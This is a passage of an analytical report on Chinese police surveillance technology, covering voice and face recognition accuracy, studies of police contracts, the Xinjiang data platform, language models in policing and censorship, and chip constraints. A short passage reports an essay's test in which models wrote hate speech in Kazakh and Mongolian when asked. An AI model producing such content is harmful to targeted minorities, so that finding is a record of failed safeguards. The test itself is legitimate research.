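iFlytek also has competitors for police work. Ping An, a financial and technology group, advertises a telephone anti-fraud platform that it built for police in Shenzhen, and says that its software meets a 2014 Ministry of Public Security standard for voiceprint algorithms. That is a vendor's claim, but it suggests that local forces were buying separate systems. iFlytek itself has moved into general-purpose AI. In China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), Liu promoted the company as a second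 option for AI developers around the world, based on its own large models and Chinese computing power.

### Voice databases outside China

Other countries used this technology before China did. The Intercept reported in 2018 that the US National Security Agency had used speaker recognition since at least 2004, eight years before the Chinese ministry began its database. The agency's targets included terrorists, drug lords and foreign politicians. Mexico announced a nationwide system in 2010, with software from a Russian company. When Interpol, the international police organisation, surveyed 91 police departments in 69 countries, more than half already ran automated speaker identification. Interpol had just finished its own four-year, €10 million system that let 192 law enforcement agencies share voice samples.

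American agencies have continued to expand their use of voice identification. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) describes a product that LEO Technologies launched in July 2026. In October, *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (Kimery, 2026) reported that the US immigration enforcement agency wanted to identify both detainees and the people who phone them, and to combine their voices with video and detention records.

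Chinese researchers are very good at recognizing people by voice. Li and colleagues, who achieved the lowest error rates above, work at Wuhan University and Duke Kunshan University, although they built their system on a speech model that the American company Meta released. Their results don't show how good iFlytek's police product is.

The Chinese programme stands out more for whose voices the police may record. Spanish police held about 3,500 voice samples, all from convicted people, when Anhui alone had 70,000 from a much wider group. Chinese law in 2017 let investigators tap phones in serious cases with approval from their own superiors, without a court warrant. On paper it was stricter about biometrics, which police could apparently collect only in connection with a specific criminal case. Human Rights Watch concluded that police who recorded migrants may have been acting outside the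 law, but people had few ways to challenge them. Recordings from iFlytek's consumer products are another possible source. The company claimed 890 million users, and its privacy statement allowed it to disclose personal information when government departments demanded it. How much it passed on is unknown.

Training a network on more speakers usually improves it, as Lin and colleagues found with *VoxBlink2*. But recording whole populations makes a police force's searches less reliable, unless it narrows them by other means.

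## Face recognition and the effect of police contracts

Face recognition is the best-tested of the biometric technologies that Chinese police use. Watrix supplied the accuracy figures for its own gait software, but Chinese face recognition companies have for years sent their software to NIST, the US standards institute, which tests it alongside other developers' software. Economists have also used Chinese government records to estimate how much police contracts help the companies that win them.

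### Skynet and Sharp Eyes

Skynet (*Tianwang*) is a network of police cameras in Chinese cities that the authorities began building in the mid-2000s. Sharp Eyes (*Xueliang*) followed about ten years later and extended camera coverage to small towns and villages. Local governments buy their own equipment under both names, so neither is a single system. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) lists Skynet among the country's flagship surveillance projects, together with a "Peaceful City Project" and a "Bright Transparency Project", apparently a translation of *Xueliang*.

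Purchase records give the best-documented camera numbers. In Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, the average prefecture, an administrative unit between a province and a county, bought 2,118 surveillance cameras per quarter. Their data cover 8,167 combinations of prefecture and quarter, or about six years in the second half of the 2010s, so the total is

2,118 × 8,167 ≈ 17 million cameras

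This is only a rough guide to how many police cameras were running. It leaves out older and private cameras, and some of the purchases presumably replaced broken equipment. Much higher totals, in the hundreds of millions, usually rest on market researchers' estimates and include cameras in shops, offices and homes. None of these figures measures how many cameras feed a face recognition system.

### How NIST tests a search

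Developers send NIST compiled software, often a research prototype, which NIST can run without learning how it works. NIST loads a database of photographs and searches it with new ones, some of people in the database and some of people who aren't. Developers never see the test photographs. The 2018 edition used more than 30 million photographs of 14.4 million people, and NIST called it the largest public, independent evaluation of face recognition. The 2019 edition used separate sets of front-facing mugshots, side views, webcam photographs and "wild" images.

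NIST reports two error rates for each algorithm. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a match. As with voice recognition, the two rates need to be read together.

The best miss rates are now so low that mistakes in the test data affect them. When NIST (2021) removed pictures that included faces on T-shirts, in tattoos and in photographs hanging on the wall behind the person, every algorithm's miss rate fell.

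### Where Chinese developers rank

Chinese companies have been at or near the top of these tests since at least 2020. In August of that year, Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* reported that Deep Glint, a Beijing company, ranked first in verification.

Chinese companies were also strong in searches. In early 2023, the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a mugshot test with 12 million people, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. But six of the eight category leaders the article names were Chinese entries. CloudWalk led four categories, including side views and border photographs, and SenseTime led two, including a smaller mugshot test with 1.6 million people. Both companies were under US sanctions at the time.

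By July 2024, NEC of Japan had a miss rate of 0.15% at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) named SenseTime among the other outstanding developers. In March 2025, the American company ROC advertised its results as the best "in the West", though Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post 'best in the West' accuracy* reports that ROC was second among Western providers on one overall measure of search accuracy. ROC compared itself only with Western companies, probably because some developers elsewhere had better results.

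IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top results in the latest edition of NIST's face search test. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports the company's own claim to first place in most scenarios, including every type of mugshot search. In verification, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* lists CloudWalk among the most accurate developers in March 2026.

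| Date | Task | Chinese developers named as leaders | Others named as leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Verification | Deep Glint | VisionLabs |
| Early 2023 | Search | CloudWalk, SenseTime | Idemia, NEC |
| July 2024 | Search | SenseTime | NEC, Idemia, Cognitec, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology |
| March 2026 | Verification | CloudWalk | QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Innovatrics |
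| August 2026 | Search | – | Idemia (its own claim) |

Chinese developers are among the world's best, but they share the top places with French, Japanese, American and other companies. The differences in accuracy are small. The algorithm that ranked 112th in one verification category in March 2026 missed about 1% of genuine matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

### From mugshots to street cameras

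In *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), the head of NIST's face tests describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which the software works. Pose, lighting, blur, low resolution, closed eyes or a covered face can all put a picture outside it. A mugshot avoids the first two problems because the person is facing the camera in good light. Within the envelope, he says, a leading algorithm will always find a person who is in the database, provided the stored photograph isn't too old and nobody has manipulated the image.

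Face recognition software can now match harder pictures than it could in 2020. That year, Paravision's algorithm was the best at matching side views, but it still missed 39% of them at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, according to Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment*. For a 2026 demonstration, Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first even from a picture taken at a 90-degree angle. In one harder picture, a Chinese algorithm found him, but only in fifteenth place. Because the demonstration used photographs of only one man, it can't establish an error rate.

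Poor pictures cause false alarms as well as misses. Grother shows that when a face is only 32 by 24 pixels, the software may give two different people a high similarity score. Turning the head away from the camera also raises both kinds of error. A police force that sets its threshold using clear photographs may therefore get more false alarms from street cameras than it expects.

The false match rate also depends on who is in the database. Grother presents results for an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics, at a threshold meant to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. Among pairs of men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about one in 24,000 when both were born in Poland and about one in 3,900 when both were born in China. A Chinese algorithm trained mostly on Chinese faces may do better, but the difference is a reason not to apply an average error rate from an international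 test to a Chinese city.

As with phone monitoring, checking crowds against a watch list produces many false alarms, even with excellent pictures. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and ten of them are wanted. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, the system flags about 100 innocent people. It probably also finds all ten wanted people, but more than 90% of its alerts are wrong.

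NIST runs a separate test on video of people who aren't posing for the camera, which is closer to how police use face recognition. But none of its tests covers a complete police system, with its dirty lenses, badly placed cameras and old software. Grother warns against relying on outdated algorithms. A company's high rank is evidence of what its researchers can build, but the police may have bought an earlier version.

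### What a police contract adds

Many Chinese face recognition companies sell both to the police and to private customers such as shops. Police work could help their commercial business by giving them access to huge amounts of video for training their software. It could also hurt that business by taking up engineers' time that would otherwise go to commercial products. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied which effect is larger.

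The economists started with 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition software. They then searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 public security contracts that involved at least one of these companies. To measure output, they counted the new programs and major upgrades that the companies registered with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as Chinese rules require. These records seem complete, at least for Megvii, since they include all 103 releases listed in its stock market prospectus. The economists used a neural network to sort the products by intended customer, after labelling 13,000 examples by hand.

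Comparing companies that had police contracts with companies that had none would have been misleading, because the winners were older, richer and more productive to begin with. Beraja and colleagues instead compared police contracts with each other. They called a contract "data-rich" if the prefecture had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median when it awarded the contract, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Both kinds bring money, prestige and official contacts, but a data-rich contract should give the company more footage. The effect of the data is then

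(change in output after a data-rich contract) − (change in output after a data-scarce contract)

In simplified form, their statistical model is

*y* = *β*₁(*T* × *D*) + *β*₂*T* + company effect + period effect + error

*y* is the number of commercial products a company has released so far. *T* marks the time before or after its first police contract, and *D* is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 otherwise. The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the period effect removes trends they all share, such as a national AI policy. *β*₁ is the extra output that comes with richer data, estimated separately for each half-year.

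Three years after a data-scarce contract, companies had released 5.8 more commercial products than the model would otherwise predict, compared with 7.7 more after a data-rich contract. The difference of 1.9 products (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9) is about 20% of what companies had produced before the contract. Output of government software rose by a further 2.9 products, or 52%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it more likely that the contracts caused the difference.

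### How footage becomes a commercial product

One 2018 contract in the dataset, from a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images. A company with such a contract can train software to follow a face from one camera to the next. It can then reuse the police data to build similar software for a shop that wants to track customers, or adapt the trained algorithm if it can't take the data away. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that government data were "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us".

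Companies may also learn to handle large datasets. After data-rich contracts, they released more software for storing, moving and managing data. To see whether this explained the commercial gains, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman controlled for how much data-management software each company had made before its contract. The result hardly changed, so they concluded that the data and the algorithms themselves were an important part of the benefit.

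The researchers also tested other explanations. The effect persisted when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, when they excluded contracts from a company's home province, where it might have political connections, and when they accounted for the contract's value and local income. To check whether police work mainly served as an advertisement, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract and so had less to prove. These subsidiaries still benefited from data-rich contracts.

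The evidence is weakest on the data transfer itself, because the economists counted cameras near the police department that signed the contract but didn't observe which footage the company received or kept. Their results are consistent with police data improving commercial software, but an unmeasured difference between places with many cameras and places with few could explain some of the effect.

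### Protest and police purchases

In a 2023 study, Beraja and colleagues asked whether political unrest leads the police to buy face recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, face recognition purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations and camera purchases by about 0.4. Police departments that had bought face recognition later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

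Unrest and police spending could both have risen for some other reason, such as rapid economic growth. The economists therefore looked at unrest they could predict from local weather. Thunderstorms, for example, may keep people off the streets but are unlikely to make the police want cameras. An algorithm chose the most useful predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, including combinations with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. With this method, the effect on purchases was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38. But the algorithm involves some randomness, and over 100 repetitions the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the simpler result.

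To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, researchers compared across prefectures the effect of weather that usually favours it. Where the police had bought one standard deviation more face recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had bought cameras along with the software, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, and neither did face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals.

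There is good evidence that police respond to unrest by buying face recognition, but weaker evidence that it prevents unrest. The estimated effect of software without cameras is barely statistically significant in some versions of the analysis and falls just short in others. The unrest data also come from news reports, which the state can censor, although the results were similar for events of differing political sensitivity (protests, demands and threats). Even if the effect is real, it may come from people staying at home because they believe the software can identify them, whether or not it can do so accurately.

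Police contracts that followed unrest also increased the companies' output. Within two years, companies with such contracts had released about ten more products, an increase of 49%, and about five of these were commercial. This number is much larger than the 1.9 in the earlier study because it measures the whole effect of winning a contract, including the money and the contacts, whereas the 1.9 measures only the extra benefit of richer data.

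The larger number is also less certain. Police contractors released 9.8 more products than companies that won non-police contracts in the same tense places. After the economists accounted for company size and contract value, the difference fell to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this adjustment removes too much of the effect, because the money is one of the ways a contract helps a company. A version based on unrest predicted from the weather gave a difference of 4.1, which was significant.

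They don't claim that repression explains most of China's success in AI, or that AI is the main reason for its political stability. In an earlier working paper on police data, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) also warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI can distort innovation, draw resources away from other work and infringe on civil liberties.

### More software, but better software?

Both studies count products, and a company can register many mediocre ones. The economists partly addressed this by counting only new products and major new versions, and by looking separately at video software, which is harder to build. The results held in both cases. Companies with more releases also had higher market values. But neither study links police contracts to lower error rates, which would connect the contracts to the NIST results.

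Sorting the products was another source of error. The neural network identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time, so some "commercial" products may have been for the government. The economists got similar results with a stricter test for commercial software, which makes this problem less serious.

In the NIST rankings, Idemia and NEC are about as accurate as the best Chinese companies, and American and European developers are close behind. Chinese police footage may have helped Chinese companies catch up faster and release more products, but developers can build excellent face recognition without it.

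It is also unclear whether the benefit carried over to language models. The studies cover only face recognition companies, and their contract data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Some of what the companies gained, such as experience with large datasets and money to hire engineers, could be useful elsewhere, and SenseTime has moved from face recognition into general-purpose models. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Z.ai out of a university and Qwen out of an e-commerce group. If police contracts had helped much in developing strong language models, face recognition specialists would probably be more prominent among the leading developers.

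### Selling surveillance abroad

The 2023 study also covers exports. It draws on a bibliography on surveillance technology in 75 countries, company announcements and news reports, and identifies 176 export deals by the Chinese companies in its data. A company was about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract that followed unrest. The study treats exports as a sign that a product is internationally competitive, although a low price or help from the Chinese government could also win a foreign customer.

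*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a separate paper by the same economists (cited in Beraja 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*), found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, above all in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in purchases from the United States. This correlation doesn't show that Chinese technology made the buyers more repressive, since governments facing protests may look for surveillance equipment wherever they can get it.

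The Ugandan government, for example, used Huawei's face recognition to crack down on dissent after protests, according to reporting by the news site Quartz summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). It was also considering sharing the data with its tax and immigration authorities. China isn't the only exporter. The deals in the 2023 study include a German security system for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau, and Israeli technology for Brazil's federal police.

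### Hong Kong's SmartView network

On 16 November 2026, police in Hong Kong activated face recognition on SmartView, a camera network that the city's government launched in 2024. The cameras are on lampposts, government buildings and police vehicles, and the authorities also plan to connect those in shopping malls. According to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026), police will also use AI to monitor crowds and read licence plates.

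Even for this single, recent network, the published camera numbers differ. Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that police have installed more than 10,000 cameras and plan to have 60,000 by 2028. Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story from the day of the launch, puts the number at more than 5,000. Both may be true, since "more than 5,000" sets no upper limit, but in that case a reader who saw only the lower figure could easily underestimate the number of cameras by half.

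The police say that only a small number of trained officers may use face recognition, and that they need a supervisor's approval each time. *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), from the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest, says the supervisor must be an inspector. According to the police, the system logs every use for later review, and officers must check any match themselves and use other methods of investigation before they act on it. The police also say they will delete video after at most 31 days and face recognition data after at most 180.

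Human review should catch many of the false matches. But the face data may outlast the video by five months, so an officer who gets a match after the first month may no longer have the footage to check it against.

All the safeguards in the police statement are internal, with officers approving and reviewing each other's work. The network's purposes are also broad, since police told Global Times that it would help them find lost children and investigate crimes, but also maintain public order and protect national security. Hong Kong authorities have used national security law to prosecute opposition politicians and activists, so protecting national security there could include tracking people for their politics. Zhao's article doesn't give an error rate for the system or name its supplier.

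## Police data platforms and language models

Police can use face and voice recognition to identify a person. A data platform links that identity to other records and picks out people for officers to investigate. The best-documented Chinese example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied it to the authorities.

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines the mobile app through which officers received the platform's instructions. The group obtained a copy of the November 2017 version in early 2018, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it. The investigators had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers. They could therefore see the app's instructions to officers, but not how often officers followed them or how the central system produced its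 results.

### What the Xinjiang platform joined and flagged

The platform took in data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and the entry systems of housing estates and schools. It also seems to have used parcel delivery records. It linked each person's records by their national identity card number. The table shows some of the situations that led the platform to send an officer a task.

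| Data | What the platform flagged | What the officer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol station and vehicle records | The person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner | Find out why and decide whether it was suspicious |
| Electricity meters | A household used an "unusual" amount of power | Choose a reason from a list, such as new appliances, renovation or "no explanation" |
| Location of phones, identity cards and vehicles | One of them had gone "off-grid" | Find out why it had disappeared |
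| Travel records | Someone had been abroad "too long" | Question the person or their relatives and record their foreign contacts |
| Checkpoint scanners | A listed person had passed through | Collect information, hold the person for interrogation or make an immediate arrest |

The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention. Some had a religious or political connection, such as unofficial imams and people who had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission. Others had merely stopped using a smartphone, had too many children or seldom used their front door. Officers also checked phones for 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. One woman told Human Rights Watch that the authorities sent her husband to a political education camp shortly after they found WhatsApp on his phone.

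Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system seemed to work through simple conditional rules. In the petrol station case, the rule is

if (person buying petrol) ≠ (registered owner), then investigate

An ordinary database can apply this rule without any machine learning. Getting the data is harder, and in Xinjiang the state did that by compulsion. Drivers had to swipe their identity cards to buy petrol. The authorities collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, and scanners at some checkpoints secretly recorded the identifying codes of people's phones.

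The platform also needed a lot of labour. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents at home, about one official for every 65 of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. One official wrote that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that their eyes were red.

Rules like these produce a huge number of false leads because people often lend each other cars. A police force that had to justify each detention in court would soon find the system useless. In Xinjiang, the people the system wrongly flagged suffered the consequences and had no effective way to object. A former detainee said an alarm went off when he entered a shopping centre a week after his release. The police advised him to stay away from public places.

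### A workaround for a divided police force

Xinjiang went further than the rest of China, but police elsewhere have pursued similar designs. According to netaskari's *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, a major effort to bring large-scale data analysis to ordinary police began in 2017. One aim was to get the notoriously fragmented provincial police forces to digitise and combine their records. Even the Xinjiang platform may have been cut off from the others. When it lost track of someone, officers could report that the person had left the region, which a national system should already have recorded.

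Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, treat this fragmentation as a main reason for the current interest in AI. Their report, which the American research organisation RAND published on 30 November, examines how Chinese security officials understand "intelligentization", the integration of AI into internal security work. They argue that President Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but has not unified the bureaucracy that carries it out. AI platforms let the central leadership see more clearly what is happening without reorganising the agencies below it. Rinaldi and Mei call this a workaround and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities.

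One likely vulnerability is that officials stop questioning the software. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank set up by the Australian government, gives two examples. Early versions of the Xinjiang platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk, while police had orders to follow it without question. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the software recommends otherwise has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. That rule may catch careless or corrupt decisions, but it also makes agreeing with the software the easiest choice.

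### What a language model adds

A rule about petrol stations is applied to structured database entries, but much of what the police know is in witness statements, chat messages and video, which people used to have to read or watch. Language models can turn this material into summaries and database entries.

To summarise a case file, the software converts scanned pages and recordings into text, then splits the text into passages short enough for the model to process. The model extracts names, dates, places and phone numbers from each passage and combines them into a timeline or a draft report, ideally with references to the original pages. An officer has to check the draft, because the model can add false details or omit a statement that supports the suspect's account.

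China's courts and prosecutors already use software of this kind. Shanghai's "206 System", which iFlytek developed and the city launched in 2019, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. Two academics with inside access found that it advised on arrest, bail and similar decisions using more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the result but did not fully disclose the data, method or error rates behind it. The 206 System came before modern chatbots, but Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025.

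A newer iFlytek system in Anhui reportedly cuts prosecutors' case review time by 50% to 70%. It handles theft, injury, traffic accident and dangerous driving cases, whose files tend to follow a pattern. That makes the saving plausible, but it doesn't show whether the prosecutors' decisions got better or worse.

Searching video by description needs a different kind of model, trained on captioned pictures. It converts images and sentences into vectors, with a picture and an accurate description of it close together. The software computes a vector for every stored image in advance. When an officer types "man in a red coat on a white scooter", it converts the words into a vector and ranks the images by the same similarity score that speaker recognition systems use to compare voices. The officer doesn't need a name or a photograph, but the search returns everyone who fits the description, so it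 narrows the possibilities without identifying anyone.

There is little evidence that Chinese police can do this reliably. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, announced in February 2025 that their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features using video and other sensors. DeepSeek's main models handled only text at the time, so other software must have first turned the video into words or labels. Many local police forces made similar announcements that year. Ryan and colleagues themselves judge that generative AI is still at a fairly early stage in "city brains", the municipal platforms that connect cameras and other sensors.

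### Censorship by machine and by hand

Online censorship is a more mature use. A platform's software first checks a post against lists of banned words and images. A model then estimates the probability *p* that the post breaks a rule, and the operator sets two thresholds:

- if *p* is above the upper threshold, the software blocks the post;
- if *p* is below the lower threshold, the post goes online;
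- if *p* is in between, a human reviewer decides.

A language model can also name the rule the post appears to break and draft a reason for the reviewer to approve or correct. Baidu, the search company, sells a service like this to other businesses. According to Baidu, the service records every decision with a label for the relevant policy and uses reviewers' corrections to train the models further.

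Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found that companies still need people to interpret satire, coded language and changes in what is politically sensitive. Their report, which also draws on procurement notices and company documents, concludes that AI "now performs much of the work" of censorship. That is probably true, given how much people post, but it is an inference. The sources are good evidence of what companies sell and whom they hire, but they don't show what share of decisions the software makes alone.

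Censors have more trouble with minority languages. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese government is developing, and in some cases testing, models to monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. DeepSeek and most other commercial models cannot do this well. Companies have little reason to build expensive models for such small markets, so the state is paying for the work.

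The question has become more pressing since a new law on "ethnic unity" took effect in mid-2026. The law forbids parents from teaching their children ideas that are "not conducive to" ethnic unity and requires authorities to improve early warning of ethnic tensions. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026), a prize-winning student essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that AI will help enforce the law by finding and deleting forbidden content, learning minority languages from state-collected data, and producing both approved content and intelligence on people under surveillance.

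In the essay's own test, models still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked. Lopez and Ottinger take this as a sign that AI's ability to police these languages lags behind what the law demands. The test is only indirect evidence for that. It shows that the developers' safeguards don't work well in Kazakh and Mongolian, but a model that writes hate speech on request may still be able to recognise it in other people's posts. The test also doesn't show how good the government's own unreleased models are. Lopez and Ottinger also assume that the state has already adapted its surveillance systems to the law, which is likely, but the test cannot confirm it.

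### Emotion-reading cameras and lie detectors

Companies have a strong incentive to add AI to whatever they sell the police. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* describes how the government's "AI+" plan, which promotes AI in almost every part of Chinese life, influenced a security conference. China's spending on police information technology rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion in 2025, according to China Daily figures cited in Tay's *How to catch a baddie* (2026).

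*The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a June 2026 police exhibition in Beijing said their equipment could assess suspects' mental state, risk level and even "core motivation". Tiandy, a camera manufacturer from Tianjin, showed a camera that measures the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people at once if they stand in front of it for about ten seconds. At a police fair in Lianyungang that September, which Tay visited during a press programme run by a Chinese public diplomacy organisation, a company displayed an AI lie detector.

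Tiandy's own figure of more than 90% accuracy refers to vital signs, not to honesty or intent. The basic idea is sound because blood flow slightly changes the colour of the skin with every heartbeat, and a camera can detect this in good light if the person keeps still. Blood pressure is much harder to measure from video. Tiandy recommends the camera for the area where people wait for interrogation, and a device that warns of a heart attack there could save lives. The company says the system can also report officers who leave a detainee unattended or question a suspect alone.

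Inferring a state of mind from a pulse is far more doubtful. An innocent person about to be interrogated by police may well have a racing heart. In 2003, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence on the polygraph, which also records pulse, breathing and sweating. The committee found that the test could do better than chance when examiners asked about a specific incident, but that the bodily changes it measures have many causes besides lying. AI can detect smaller changes than a polygraph examiner, but this doesn't solve the problem if the changes are ambiguous.

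Facial expressions are no more reliable. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research in 2019 and found that angry people often don't scowl, and that people scowl for many other reasons, such as concentration. Software that recognises scowls very accurately can therefore still be wrong about whether someone is angry.

A fair test of a lie detector would use people who were not in its training data, with independent proof of who was lying, and would report how many truthful people it flagged as lying. Without such tests, there is no good reason to believe that these products can detect lies or intentions.

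Some Chinese institutions have bought emotion-reading technology. Ryan and colleagues describe a roll-call system at Panyu Prison in Guangzhou that flagged prisoners who supposedly looked angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan said it used DeepSeek to warn staff of "abnormal emotional fluctuations". The use of these systems is not evidence that they work. Prisoners who know they are being scanned for anger may learn to hide it.

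Sales of other products are also weak evidence of quality. Tay reports that Nexwise has sold 30 Chinese cities its patrol robot dog, which can fire a net at someone holding a knife. The company says it trained the robot to respond on its own to more than 200 situations. The sales show demand, but the police would also need to know how often the robot fires at the wrong person.

### The official case for AI policing

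Chinese officials present these technologies as a public benefit. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, says that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and that AI was a main driver of the country's growing safety. It also describes police robots in the eastern city of Wuxi that direct traffic, answer questions about residence permits and enter dangerous places ahead of officers.

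The article also covers fraud prevention, probably the most convincing of the claimed benefits. Police use models to look for warning signs such as frequent video calls from unknown accounts. Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026) reports that the national anti-fraud app now includes an AI tool that helps users check suspicious content. Such an app can save someone's money, and its mistaken warnings do little harm.

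As part of the same official campaign, Chinese police investigated over 170 cases of AI-generated online rumours in the first half of 2026 and took action against more than 190 people. Some of these rumours may have been harmful frauds, but the authorities also use "rumour" for criticism they want to suppress.

The 12.8% fall doesn't show that AI reduced crime. Recorded crime also depends on the economy, how many victims go to the police and how the police count cases. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare similar cities that adopted the technology at different times, and Beijing Review doesn't include such a comparison.

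### Whether police need frontier models

Chinese models were some months behind the frontier in 2026. CAISI estimated in April that DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed by about eight months. That gap hardly matters for most police work, because a model that could summarise a theft case well last year can still do so. Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 to its city brain within weeks of the model's release in January 2025. Because R1 is open-weight, an agency can run it on its own servers and keep its records there. The Xinjiang platform helped the authorities detain people on a vast scale without using a language model.

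Compute may matter more than model quality. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) analysed leaked files from Geedge Networks, a company that sells internet monitoring and censorship systems. Geedge's researchers wanted to use language models to combine people's locations, contacts and browsing into profiles, and to predict what "harmful" individuals would do next. In 2024 they discussed "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that run AI, and afterwards shifted towards knowledge graphs, an older method that stores people and their connections as a fixed network.

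Benson and Goldstein conclude that US export controls on chips seem to have slowed the company down, and they recommend stricter controls. The timing is consistent with this, but demand for chips was also rising quickly across China, and a small company might have struggled to get them even without the controls. The files don't show how accurate the predictions were.

A rough calculation shows why chips could be the constraint. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it reads. R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters at a time. Suppose the authorities wanted it to read 5,000 tokens of messages and browsing per person per day, on chips that each manage 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, about a third of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's A800, which Geedge used. For the 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, this would take

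(13 million × 5,000 × 2 × 37 billion) / (10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 560 chips

Reading the messages of all 1.4 billion people in China with a larger model would take about 60,000 chips, not counting those needed to generate replies. A small model with one billion parameters could read them with about 1,600 chips and pass on only the suspicious ones. A state that is short of chips therefore has good reason to use a weaker model for most of the work, even if it has a stronger one.

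Better models would still help with some tasks. They should understand satire and coded language better, and they could work through long, complicated investigations with less supervision. In Uyghur or Tibetan, however, the main obstacle is a shortage of text and speech to train on, and a Chinese developer can't solve that just by matching the best American model in English or Chinese.

Predicting unrest is the most ambitious goal, and a more capable model may not be enough to achieve it. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that warns police as soon as an incident begins to develop, and reviews recordings of any incidents it missed in order to improve. False alarms are harder to learn from, because when police detain someone who has not yet done anything, nobody finds out whether that person would have caused trouble. If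 the system then treats the detention as proof that its warning was right, it will learn to flag more people like them.

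## Chinese AI researchers and universities

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many commentators described its developers as young and inexperienced. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, checked this against publication records. Their study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, covers the 223 people who contributed to DeepSeek's first five papers. They found 211 of them in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, and traced the institutions of 201.

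Of those 201 authors, 111 (55%) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had an American affiliation at some point, most of them for one year. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its many institutes had the most links to the team, with 53 authors, compared with 21 for Peking University and 16 for Tsinghua University.

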